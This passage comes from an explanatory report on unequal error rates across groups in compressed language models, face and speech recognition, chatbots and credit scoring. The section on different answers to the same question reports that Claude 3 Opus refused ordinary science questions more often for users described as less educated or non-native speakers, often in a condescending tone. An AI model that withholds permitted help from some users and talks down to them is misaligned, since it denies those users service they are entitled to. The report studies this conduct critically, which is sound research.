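| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

If one weight must be removed, pruning with the English sample removes B, which Swahili depends on. Pruning with a sample that is one-tenth Swahili removes C instead, and both languages lose a little accuracy. The same number of weights remain either way, so changing the sample works like changing the error measure in rate-distortion theory.

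In *Calibrating Beyond English*, Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026) tested this on 4-bit quantization by changing the languages of the sample text while keeping the total amount constant. The table gives the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B, rounded with GPTQ, on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so a lower number means better predictions.

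| Language | Before quantization | After, English sample | After, ten-language sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.3 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| French | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Swahili | 6.5 | 8.7 | 7.2 |
| Hausa | 11.0 | 19.0 | 14.3 |
| Sotho | 17.6 | 28.5 | 20.7 |
| Xhosa | 69.3 | 89.3 | 77.4 |
| Average of all ten languages | 15.8 | 21.6 | 18.1 |

Quantization raised average perplexity by 5.8 with the English sample and by 2.3 with the ten-language sample. All ten languages, including English, did better with the ten-language sample, so helping the smaller languages did not hurt the majority. The test used the same ten languages as that sample, which favours this result, but a sample drawn from 112 languages also did better than English alone, with an average perplexity of 19.3.

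The effect depended on the method. GPTQ rounds weights a few at a time and uses patterns in the sample to adjust the rest and make up for the error. AWQ uses the sample only to find the most active channels, then scales up their weights so that rounding damages them less. The same channels were the most active in every language, so changing the sample shifted AWQ's average perplexity by no more than about 0.35. AWQ's averages were also lower than the unquantized model's. This is surprising, because AWQ removes precision, and it makes the averages hard to interpret.

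A badly chosen calibration sample can also do harm. Calibrating GPTQ on Swahili alone raised Llama's perplexity in all ten languages, even Swahili. Chimoto and colleagues found that this sample lacked the extreme signals that occur in other text. Samples that improved perplexity brought only small gains on tasks. On Global MMLU, accuracy rose from 48.9% with the English sample to 50.2% with the ten-language one, and each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

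Pandhare and Dhoka (2026), in *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models*, studied a cruder form of pruning that removes whole blocks. The method gives each block a score,

influence = 1 − average similarity between the signal entering the block and the signal leaving it,

and removes the blocks that change the signal least. In three small models, the later blocks had 21% to 56% more influence on Hindi, Marathi and Tamil text than on English text. An English sample therefore made some of them look more expendable than they were.

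They then compared an English sample with an equally large mixture of English, Hindi and Marathi, leaving out Tamil to test whether a language outside the mixture would also benefit. With six blocks removed from Qwen2.5-1.5B, perplexity for the three Indian languages rose by an average of 88.9% with the English sample and 30.8% with the mixture. In Gemma-2-2B, the mixture helped all three languages, including Tamil, at every level of pruning.

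The result was different for Llama-3.2-1B. The English sample led to the removal of blocks 12 and 13, while the mixed sample led to the removal of blocks 12 and 14. The change improved results in Hindi and Marathi, but perplexity in Tamil became about 17.5 times as high as with the English sample. When more blocks were removed, both samples led to the same choice of blocks, and the model failed in every language. A mixed sample protects the groups it contains but may harm a group that nobody thought to include. Training to improve results for the worst-off known group can have the same effect.

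Two other studies show how much the calibration sample can change a pruned model's abilities. Wen and colleagues found that a balanced sample of languages raised their pruned Qwen model's accuracy on both written and multiple-choice answers, although it did not narrow the gap between the two. von Rad and colleagues calibrated on mathematics and science questions instead of web text. This raised the accuracy of Llama pruned with SparseGPT on school mathematics problems from 36.9% to 55.0%, compared with 76.8% for the unpruned model. In quantized models, the same change did not significantly improve reasoning and sometimes damaged other skills.

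### Priorities against bits

A rough comparison suggests that, for GPTQ, a poor sample can do about as much harm as losing a bit. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, going from 4 bits to 3 raised Llama's perplexity on English text from 8.4 to 10.0, or 19%. In those of Chimoto and colleagues, keeping 4 bits but switching from the ten-language sample to the English one raised average perplexity across the ten languages by the same 19%. The test texts differ, so the match is partly luck. For AWQ, losing a bit raised perplexity far more than any change of sample did.

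At 2 bits, GPTQ's perplexity on English text rose to more than 1,600, and probably no choice of calibration sample would fix that. AQLM, a method that replaces small groups of weights with entries from learned lists, reached 11.6 with the same 2 bits. The number of bits therefore sets a limit, and the method and the sample determine how close a model comes to that limit and for whom. Better calibration will not remove every gap, because Soualhi found unequal losses even when compression used no sample text. It also cannot add what the original model never learned about a language.

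## Audits of face recognition, speech recognition and chatbots

In the experiments on pruning and quantization, researchers could alter a model and see how the change affected each group. Auditors of commercial products can rarely do that. Instead, they send the product photographs, recordings or questions whose right answers they know, then compare the errors by group. This measures the service people get, including the effects of whatever the company has built around the model.

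### Guessing the gender of a face

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that labels a face as male or female. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, labelled each person's gender and skin type, and ran the pictures through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. Overall error rates were between 6.3% and 12.1%. Each product misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8% (Microsoft), 34.5% (Megvii) and 34.7% (IBM).

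The gap shrank quickly after the audit became public. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that error for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Megvii and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon's product, which the first audit had left out, misclassified 31.4% of them. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw gender prediction. Microsoft said it had both expanded its training data and improved its classifier, so it is unclear from its progress which change mattered.

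### False matches and false non-matches

Face recognition software decides whether two photographs show the same person. It turns each photograph into a list of numbers, compares the lists and produces a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system reports a match when the score reaches it.

A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score above the similarity threshold, and a false non-match occurs when two photographs of the same person score below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. The same trade-off applies when a system searches a database for one face, where the errors are usually called false positives and misses.

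Who is harmed by a face recognition error depends on how the system is used. A false non-match inconveniences someone trying to unlock a phone. In a police search, a false non-match helps the person in the photograph avoid investigation, while a false match can make an uninvolved person in the database a suspect.

In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a test of 189 face recognition algorithms and found that error rates differed between demographic groups in most of them. False match rates for Asian and African American faces were often 10 to 100 times those for white faces. The gaps in false matches were much larger than those in false non-matches, according to NIST's announcement. Many algorithms developed in Asia had no such large gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the developers' choice of training photographs contributed to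 the gap in other algorithms.

Some current products still have large gaps in accuracy between groups. In *Face Recognition*, a June talk, NIST researcher Grother (2026) showed results for one algorithm on pairs of different men aged 20 to 35. With the same threshold worldwide, the algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of men born in Poland, 1 in 1,600 born in Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 born in Ghana.

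A search makes many comparisons, so even an error rate of 1 in 1,550 can make a false match likely. Suppose the system checks a man against photographs of 1,000 other men of his age and country, and each comparison is independent. The chance of at least one false match is about 4% for the Polish man and 48% for the Ghanaian man. Operators of search systems normally reduce this risk by setting a stricter threshold than this one, which causes more false non-matches for everyone.

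NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes how the institute now tests face searches. The test searches a database of about 728,000 border-crossing photographs with 858,000 photographs from visa-style applications. It covers eight groups, defined by sex and four regions of birth. Region stands in for ethnicity, which the records lack.

The gaps between groups vary widely from one algorithm to another. NIST's examples include a false positive rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and one about 19 times as high for West African women. Another algorithm's rates for every group were within three times its rate for Eastern European women. A buyer can therefore avoid much of the inequality by choosing a different algorithm.

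The mix of people in the database distorts these ratios. It contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women, and false positives tend to come from the same group as the person in the searched photo. East Asian women therefore have more than three times as many possible false matches as Eastern European women, and West African women have fewer than half as many. Dividing by the number of women in each group changes the ratios from 200 and 19 to roughly 60 and 50. NIST warns that the table is useful for comparing algorithms on this database but does not predict the rates on another.

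The two kinds of error also seem to have different causes. According to NIST's results page, *FRTE Demographics*, false non-matches depend strongly on picture quality, which suffers, for instance, when a camera underexposes dark skin or is at the wrong height for a very tall person. False matches differ between groups even in excellent photographs. NIST suggests that under-representation in the training data can cause this, but its tests examine only the algorithms' output and cannot confirm it.

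### The police search at five thresholds

British police search about 19 million custody photographs, taken when people are detained, to identify suspects from sources such as security cameras. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tests the software they use, made by the German company Cognitec. The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, commissioned the test.

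The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers. Most were hired through agencies for actors and extras, and some were teenage police cadets. The laboratory added these to a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white people. It then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

Without a threshold, the software lists the most similar faces, and the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. That leaves hardly any room for a gap in accuracy between groups. But the software also returns a list when the person isn't in the database, and everyone on that list is the wrong person. A threshold is meant to keep such people off the list. The table shows how the errors changed when a threshold was used.

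| Threshold | False positives, Black women | False positives, white women | Misses, Black men | Misses, white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.85 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.70 | 71.6% | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the system produced no false positives for anyone, but it missed more Black people than white people and more white people than Asian people. At 0.80, the miss rates no longer differed by race, but the false positive rates did, at 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so an audit that reported race without sex would have hidden that Black women had the worst results.

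The difference and the ratio again moved in opposite directions. When the threshold was lowered from 0.80 to 0.70, the difference between the false positive rates of Black and white women grew from about 10 percentage points to 57, while the ratio fell from about 100 to 5. The ratio at 0.80 is also sensitive to small counts. The laboratory ran about ten of these searches per volunteer, or roughly 800 for the 82 white women, so their rate of 0.1% means about one false positive, and a second would have halved the ratio. The gap itself is not in doubt, because the 60 Black women had nearly 60 false positives in total.

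These errors affect people in the database, whom police might then investigate. Most of them resemble the person searched for in sex and ethnicity. The laboratory estimated their sex and ethnicity if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests, but at a threshold of 0.70 they would be 9% of the wrong people at the top of the list. White men would be 69% of the searches and 29% of the wrong people. The laboratory notes that the choice of whom to search for can affect the balance of the list more than the algorithm does.

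### Who chooses the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias from an earlier review in September 2024, more than a year before the public did, according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained about losing leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

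The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold police now use, but the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test suggests that it is about 0.80 or below. The *Summary* reports that, at the police setting, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. In the laboratory's figures, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. At those thresholds, at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned somebody else.

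In its defence, the Home Office says a match is only a lead. A trained operator checks every result by eye, an investigating officer reviews it, and police must look for other evidence before they act. The laboratory did not test these checks, so their effect on the gap is unknown. They don't always work. In January 2026, after a mistaken face match, police arrested a man for a burglary committed 100 miles from where he had been, according to his barristers at Doughty Street Chambers. He is suing Thames Valley Police.

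A better algorithm may reduce unequal errors more than a better threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports the same test on the software that the Home Office has bought as a replacement. Every search for a person in the database gave the correct record a score of at least 3,981, and no search for an absent person gave a score above 3,051. Any threshold between those two scores therefore produced no errors for any group.

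Outside that range, the gaps reappeared. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.8% for white men, although the laboratory found only the differences by age statistically significant. At 7,727, the system missed 9.8% of the photographs of Black women and 4.7% of those of Black men, the reverse of the pattern in the older software. The scores still differed between groups, but the algorithm separated matches from non-matches so well that a careful operator could avoid unequal error rates.

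The police database will be a harder test, because it holds about 105 times as many photographs as the laboratory's and pictures from security cameras are worse than those of a cooperative volunteer. Finding no false positives in 3,914 searches is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.08%. If each extra photograph added the same small chance of error, that limit would rise to about 8% in the full database. The true rate is probably lower, because the gap between the two ranges of scores leaves some margin, and NIST notes that error doesn't grow this simply in every algorithm. The Home Office says it will base the settings on the laboratory's evidence and monitor the results, but the police can later change the settings as a matter of operational policy.

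The laboratory considers a system equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, but a small test is less likely than a large one to detect a significant difference. In the Cognitec test, for example, the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.85 was 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for white women, and this difference did not count as significant.

Essex Police scan crowds with live cameras for people on a watchlist, and commissioned tests of the system from the University of Cambridge and the National Physical Laboratory. The force's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that both found the software better at recognising Black men on the watchlist than any other group. Only Cambridge judged the difference statistically significant. The force paused its deployments after the Cambridge result, then resumed with a threshold of 55, one of three at which the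 laboratory had found no significant bias.

This gap is hard to describe as unequal service, because the group that the system recognises best is also the one that police stop most reliably. Neither study found excessive false alerts, and such errors can be too rare to compare by group. POST, the UK Parliament's research office, reports that only ten of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were false.

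### Transcribing speech

The standard measure for speech recognition is the word error rate,

(words replaced + words left out + words added) / words actually spoken.

Suppose someone says "she been working at the school since May" and the software writes "she's been working at school since May". It has replaced one of the eight words and left out another, so the word error rate is 25%. The measure treats all words alike, so leaving out "the" counts as much as leaving out "not".

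Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on nearly 20 hours of recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched the two sets of recordings by the speakers' age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and every system had a gap. Microsoft's had the lowest error rates, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's had the highest, at 45% and 23%. Transcripts with at least half the words wrong, which are close to useless, made up 23% of those for Black speakers and 1.6% of those for white speakers.

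The Black speakers came from North Carolina, Washington, D.C., and New York State, and the white speakers came from California, so the difference in error between the groups could partly reflect region. But among the Black speakers, error also rose with the number of features of African American English in their speech, which suggests that dialect contributed.

Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the part of the system at fault. A speech recogniser of that period typically combined an acoustic model, which relates sounds to words, with a language model, which estimates how likely a sequence of words is. Even on short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in the same words, the error rate was about twice as high for Black speakers. Vocabulary and grammar can't explain that difference, so the researchers traced it to the acoustic models and suggested that these had been trained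 on too little speech by Black Americans. They could not check this because the companies do not publish their training data.

A later audit found a failure that the word error rate does not reveal. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In about 1% of the clips, Whisper added phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Nearly two fifths of these additions were harmful in some way, for example by referring to violence. Long pauses made the additions more likely, and people with aphasia pause more.

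All these figures are for products from 2019 to 2023. The companies have since replaced many of the models, and the repeat of *Gender Shades* showed that old gaps are a poor guide to new ones. An official laboratory tests new face recognition algorithms as developers submit them and publishes the errors by group, but evidence on speech recognition comes mostly from single studies that soon go out of date. Dialect still causes problems. *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers* (Burke, 2025) describes a radio presenter who tested Derby City Council's telephone assistant on air in July 2025. The assistant struggled with Derbyshire words such as "mardy", which means sulky or complaining. This was a single call, so it does not show how often such failures occur.

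### A shopping assistant and the missing verb

Chatbots are harder to audit than face recognition because the questions people ask them often have no single right answer. Many earlier studies of dialect asked language models to judge a writer rather than help them. In one common method, researchers gave a model paired tweets, one in African American English and one rewritten in standard English, and asked what job or criminal sentence the author deserved.

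Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, found two faults with this approach. The tweets are unrelated to what people ask chatbots to do, and in a widely used set of pairs, the two versions differ in more than dialect. The paid workers who rewrote the tweets were told to use formal punctuation and no emoticons, and they also removed swear words that they should have kept. In more than 10% of the pairs, the original contained more swearing than the rewrite. A model that responds badly to swearing would then appear to respond badly to African American English.

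Harvey and colleagues propose testing whether a chatbot does its job equally well for people who write differently. They applied the method to Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, in five steps:

1. Choose the chatbot and a way to reach it, in this case the Amazon mobile app.
2. Collect realistic requests. They used questions that Amazon had itself published as examples.
3. Rewrite each question in other dialects. They used Multi-VALUE, software that applies grammatical rules recorded by linguists, to produce African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English.
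4. Send every version to the chatbot. Each also came in lower case, then without punctuation, then with typing errors, which made 720 prompts in all.
5. Mark the answers. They counted an answer as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked the information, and as incorrect if it was false or ignored the product in question.

Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than in standard American English, and more unsure answers to questions in Indian and Singaporean English. Typing errors made the gaps worse. The researchers traced many of the failures to the omission of the verb "to be", which African American and Singaporean English allow, as in "This jacket machine washable?" When questions about a particular product included the verb, Rufus answered 6 of 108 incorrectly (6%). When they left it out, it answered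 25 of 36 incorrectly (69%), usually by searching for other jackets instead of reading the page about this one.

Harvey and colleagues conclude that training Rufus to handle this pattern could greatly improve its service to people who write in these dialects. The fault may lie in how Rufus chooses between answering a question and running a search, rather than in the language model's knowledge of dialect. Shoppers often type keywords without verbs, so Rufus may take "this jacket machine washable" for a search. If so, the remedy is to change how Rufus makes that choice, and a larger model might not help.

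The main limitation is that the questions were converted into each dialect by software, which changes grammar but hardly any vocabulary. It left many of the Chicano English questions identical to the originals and altered some Appalachian ones so heavily that the researchers had to generate them again. They say the results show bias against text in African American English, and that showing bias against Black Americans would require prompts written by people. They would have preferred to recruit speakers of the dialects, but many outside auditors cannot afford to.

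The researchers also audited a copy of Rufus, which they made by giving GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own. They sent the copy 1,620 prompts. On more than 90% of the prompts given to both, the copy and the real Rufus matched in whether they gave an unsure answer. The copy also gave unsure answers more often in the minority dialects. It had no access to Amazon's product pages, so the researchers could not test whether its answers were correct.

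Studies that use native speakers have looked more at tone than at accuracy. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 text by speakers of ten varieties of English and had native speakers rate the responses. For varieties other than standard American and British English, the raters found 9% more failures of comprehension, 15% more condescension and 25% more demeaning content. GPT-4 understood the prompts better than GPT-3.5 but stereotyped the writers more. A German study that Burke describes tested newer models, including GPT-5 mini, and found that they tended to describe dialect writers as uneducated or as farm workers. It did not measure whether the models gave those writers worse answers.

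### Different answers to the same question

An audit can also keep the question fixed and change only what the chatbot is told about the person asking. The MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* describes how researchers at MIT tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 this way. They placed a short biography before each question, varying the user's schooling, command of English and country of origin. The questions came from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

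All three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little formal education or a non-native speaker of English, and least accurate when it described someone who was both. Claude 3 Opus also did significantly worse for users from Iran than for equally educated Americans. It refused to answer nearly 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers read the refusals and judged 43.7% of those to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, compared with under 1% of those to highly educated users.

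This result is hard to explain by underfitting. Claude 3 Opus refused some questions about subjects such as anatomy and nuclear power when the user was a less educated Iranian or Russian, but answered the same questions correctly for other users. A model without enough capacity to store a fact would fail everyone who asked for it. Jad Kabbara, one of the researchers, suspects that the cause is the later stage of training that teaches a model how to behave, which may encourage it to withhold information from users it might mislead.

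The biographies were invented, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot by listing their schooling. The MIT researchers worry, however, that features that remember details from earlier conversations could supply the same information without the user intending it. The paper appeared at a conference in January 2026, but the three models it tested date from 2023 and 2024. Their makers have all released newer ones, so the results may not reflect how models behave in 2026.

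### From the size of a gap to its cause

The British test of the Cognitec software found false positive rates of 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women at a threshold of 0.80. It identified the women affected as those with photographs in the police database whom the software confuses with somebody else. Repeated tests can also show whether a gap is closing. According to Biometric Update, a trade publication, the rate at which Cognitec's algorithms falsely matched West African women aged 65 and over in NIST's tests fell from 1.9% in a 2018 version to 0.5% in a 2024 version. British police were using an older version. Even the improved rate is more than 150 times the overall rate of 0.003% at which NIST sets the threshold.

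The software seems to be worse at telling Black women apart than White women, even when each group has its own threshold. If Black women's scores were simply shifted upwards, a higher threshold for them would give both groups the same error rates. But at 0.80, White women had 0.1% false positives and 1.4% misses, and none of the tested thresholds gave Black women rates that low on both counts. At 0.85, for example, Black women had 1.2% false positives and 2.0% misses. The difference in misses is small enough to be chance, but the difference in false positives is not.

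The test cannot show whether the gap came from too small a network, too few training photographs of Black women, noise or wrong labels. The laboratory had no access to the training photographs and could not enlarge the network, so it could not calculate an excess error. Cognitec's progress between 2018 and 2024 doesn't identify the cause either, because the company may have changed the data, the network and the training method together.

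## Studies that separate underfitting from scarce data, noise and wrong labels

A researcher with the training data can enlarge the model, add examples or supply new measurements, and see which change narrows the gap between groups. Several studies have done this with records of real people, and in most of them underfitting mattered less than the experiments on shrunken networks might suggest.

### Noise, bias and variance

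Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's error into three parts:

group's error = noise + bias + variance.

The definitions of bias and variance assume that the same kind of model is trained many times, each time on a new random sample of people. For each person, the most common answer among those models is the main prediction. Noise has the same meaning as before. Bias is the error caused by the main prediction differing from the best prediction possible with the available features, and variance is the error caused by individual models differing from the main prediction. "Bias" is a statistical term here and does not mean prejudice. Underfitting produces bias, while having too few examples for the model's capacity produces variance.

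The gap between groups A and B is then

gap = |(noise A − noise B) + (bias A − bias B) + (variance A − variance B)|.

Two groups can have equal error rates for different reasons, because differences in the sources of error can cancel out. Chen and colleagues also prove that if the noise differs between groups, a model can have equal errors only if it uses extra information or does worse than the best possible model for at least one group.

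The sum is exact for squared error but needs adjusting for yes-or-no predictions. Suppose nine in ten patients with a certain record survive, so the best prediction is "survives" and the noise is 10%. If eight in ten retrained models predict survival, their average error for such patients is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%. If only three in ten predict survival, the main prediction is wrong and the average error is 66%. Variance reduces the error here, because the models that disagree with the main prediction are usually right. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the variance wherever the main prediction is wrong, and multiply the noise by a factor that depends on how often the models give the best answer.

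Bias also differs from excess error because it is measured against the best possible prediction of any kind, rather than the best model of the same class. If no straight line fits a group well, a shared straight line can have zero excess error for that group but a large bias.

### Estimating the parts

Variance is the easiest part to estimate. The researcher retrains the model on random subsets of the data and counts how often its predictions change.

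Noise is much harder to estimate, because measuring it directly would require comparing the outcomes of many people with identical features. With a hundred features, hardly any two people are identical. Researchers use approximations, such as checking how often a person's most similar neighbours had a different outcome, but without assumptions about the population, no estimate of noise is guaranteed to approach the true value as data accumulate. Bias is the error left after subtracting noise and variance, so Chen and colleagues concede that it is "not identifiable in general".

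Comparing two models on the same data is easier because the noise is the same for both. If a larger model narrows the gap between groups after allowing for variance, the smaller one had more bias for the worse-served group. The noise cancels exactly for squared error but only roughly for yes-or-no predictions, where it is multiplied by a factor that can differ between the models.

A learning curve shows how error falls as training data increase. Chen and colleagues fit each group's error with

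error = α × n^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of training examples and α, β and δ are numbers estimated from the results. The first part shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. The floor, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and it combines noise with any bias that more data cannot remove. A learning curve can therefore separate scarce data from the other causes, but it can't separate underfitting from noise.

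### Training error, test error and remedies

A quicker check is to compare a group's error on the training examples with its error on new people.

| Error on the group's training examples | Error on new members of the group | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | About as high | Bias or noise | A richer model class, then better features if that fails |
| Low | High | Variance, or noise that the model has memorised | More examples from the group |
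| Low | Low | None of the three | Checking the labels |

The wet farms have the same error on training and new examples, so they fall in the first row, but the check cannot show whether underfitting or noise causes that error.

High training error is strong evidence of underfitting if another model or training method can reduce it. Training that focused on the worst-performing group reduced this error on the bird photographs used by Sagawa and colleagues, so hardly any of it came from noise.

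The check is less useful for large networks, which can memorise every training example, including the mislabelled ones. Their training error is then zero for every group, and an accuracy gap between groups on new people could come from noise or variance. Low training error still rules out underfitting in the narrow sense.

### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues applied their method to three prediction tasks. In the first, they used census records of 32,561 American adults to train a random forest to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, without giving it each person's sex. The model's error rate was 8.5 percentage points (plus or minus 6.9) higher for men than for women, but it missed 44.8% of high-earning women compared with 38.8% of high-earning men.

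Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in missed high earners by 40%. Fitted curves suggested that even with unlimited data, that gap would be about 4 points, down from 6 with the full data, and the gap in false positives would be about 8 points. Logistic regression and decision trees gave similar results, which suggests that model class was not the main cause of the gaps.

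Noise was probably a large part of it. An estimate based on similar neighbours put the lowest achievable error at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Another method, based on the statistical distance between high and low earners, put it at no more than 4% for men and 2.7% for women. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one method is wrong, but both gave higher figures for men.

The researchers also looked for groups with an especially wide gap. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other jobs, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available features explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that finer job categories might narrow the gap.

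The second task was to predict deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients from clinical notes, using logistic regression. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only about 3% of patients and White patients made up about 71%. Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%), yet the model's error rates for them were very different. So neither a group's size nor its death rate was enough to predict its error.

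Among patients whose notes concerned cancer, error ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other". More notes of the same kind seemed unlikely to help, so Chen and colleagues recommended collecting laboratory results and fuller medical histories. The data include only 832 Hispanic patients, and fewer with cancer, so the exact figures are uncertain.

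In the third task, a model predicted star ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews, 18% of them for books by women. The average squared error was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. The fitted floors, which estimate the error that would remain with unlimited data, were close to 0.001 for both groups, so Chen and colleagues concluded that more reviews of women's books might eliminate the gap.

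A floor of 0.001 is implausible because it would mean that a model with enough data could predict almost every rating from the text to within a few hundredths of a star, yet two readers can write much the same review and give different ratings. A direct test gives better evidence that scarce data caused the gap. The researchers fixed the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and increased the number for women's books from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error for women's books fell well below the error for men's. Adding more features, by contrast, reduced overall error without narrowing the gap.

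### Thin credit files

Credit scoring provides the largest test on real people. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) used the records of 50 million American consumers to study VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who repaid has a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaulted. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

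Lenders never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid a mortgage. Blattner and Nelson therefore checked whether each applicant, approved or rejected, fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a car loan or credit card, within two years. On this measure, the score's AUC was 7% lower for applicants from ethnic minorities than for others and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

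They then tested whether the scoring model was at fault. Using 364,979 mortgage applicants and up to 219 facts from each credit report, they trained a logistic regression and two methods based on decision trees, which are more flexible. They also trained separate models for each group and reweighted the data so that groups counted equally. None of these changes affected the gap much. The separate models used similar facts in similar ways, so sharing one model did little to reduce accuracy for the minority.

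Blattner and Nelson tested whether having too few examples could have hidden the benefit of separate models. They cut the number of non-minority applicants to match the minority group. Accuracy did not drop much, so the smaller sample was probably large enough.

The credit files explained much more. AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Files with a past default were also less informative about the future. The researchers sorted applicants into nine types of file by length, past defaults and whether they included a mortgage. The mix of file types accounted for 0.025 of the 0.054 gap in AUC for minority applicants, or 46%, and for 53% of the gap by income.

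Most of the remaining gap was among people with no past default. Information about payday loans, which ordinary credit bureaus often lack, did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suggest that less stable incomes may make a first default harder to predict for minority and low-income borrowers.

A thin file contains too little information about one person, which is a different problem from having too few training examples. Adding a million more people with thin files would do little to improve the model's predictions about any one of them. Under the definitions used here, this is noise, and the remedy is more information about each person. Thin files can still result from past treatment, because people who are refused credit cannot build a record of repaying it. Using a model of the mortgage market, the researchers estimated that making scores equally precise for all groups would reduce gaps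 in approval rates by up to half.

AUC measures only how well a score ranks people within a group. If a model overestimated every minority applicant's risk by the same amount, its AUC for that group would not change, but a lender using a single cut-off would refuse more of them. The study therefore gives good evidence that limited capacity did not cause the difference in ranking accuracy, but weaker evidence about whether it caused other errors.

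### Who gained from flexible lending models

More accurate predictions do not always benefit the people they describe. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine learning models that predict default on American mortgages. Borrowers gain from the machine learning model if it estimates a lower risk of default for them than the traditional model does. The paper found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain.

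Their presentation slides explain how this could happen. Suppose default risk rises at both extremes of some measure x, so that

risk = 2% + 1% × x².

Both groups have a mean of zero on x, but its variance is 1 in the majority, which makes up 90% of borrowers, and 4 in the minority. The best-fitting straight line is flat and predicts a 3.3% risk for everyone. A model that can fit the curved relationship between x and risk predicts an average risk of 3% for the majority and 6% for the minority.

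The straight line underfits, and its errors are largest for the minority, as the capacity claim implies. But those errors make minority borrowers' loans cheaper, and a more flexible model would remove that advantage. This matters for the definition of quality-of-service harm because accuracy measures service well only for people who benefit from accurate predictions.

A flexible model could change predictions for a group in two ways. It can fit the relationship between features and default more closely, as in the example, or it can infer an excluded trait such as race from the other features. Fuster and colleagues attribute the changes in their simulated loan market mainly to the closer fit.

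In a column for VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, the researchers explain that the machine learning model in their simulation helped disadvantaged groups to get mortgages. But among people who got one, interest rates became more unequal, both between groups and within them.

### Balanced data and unequal difficulty

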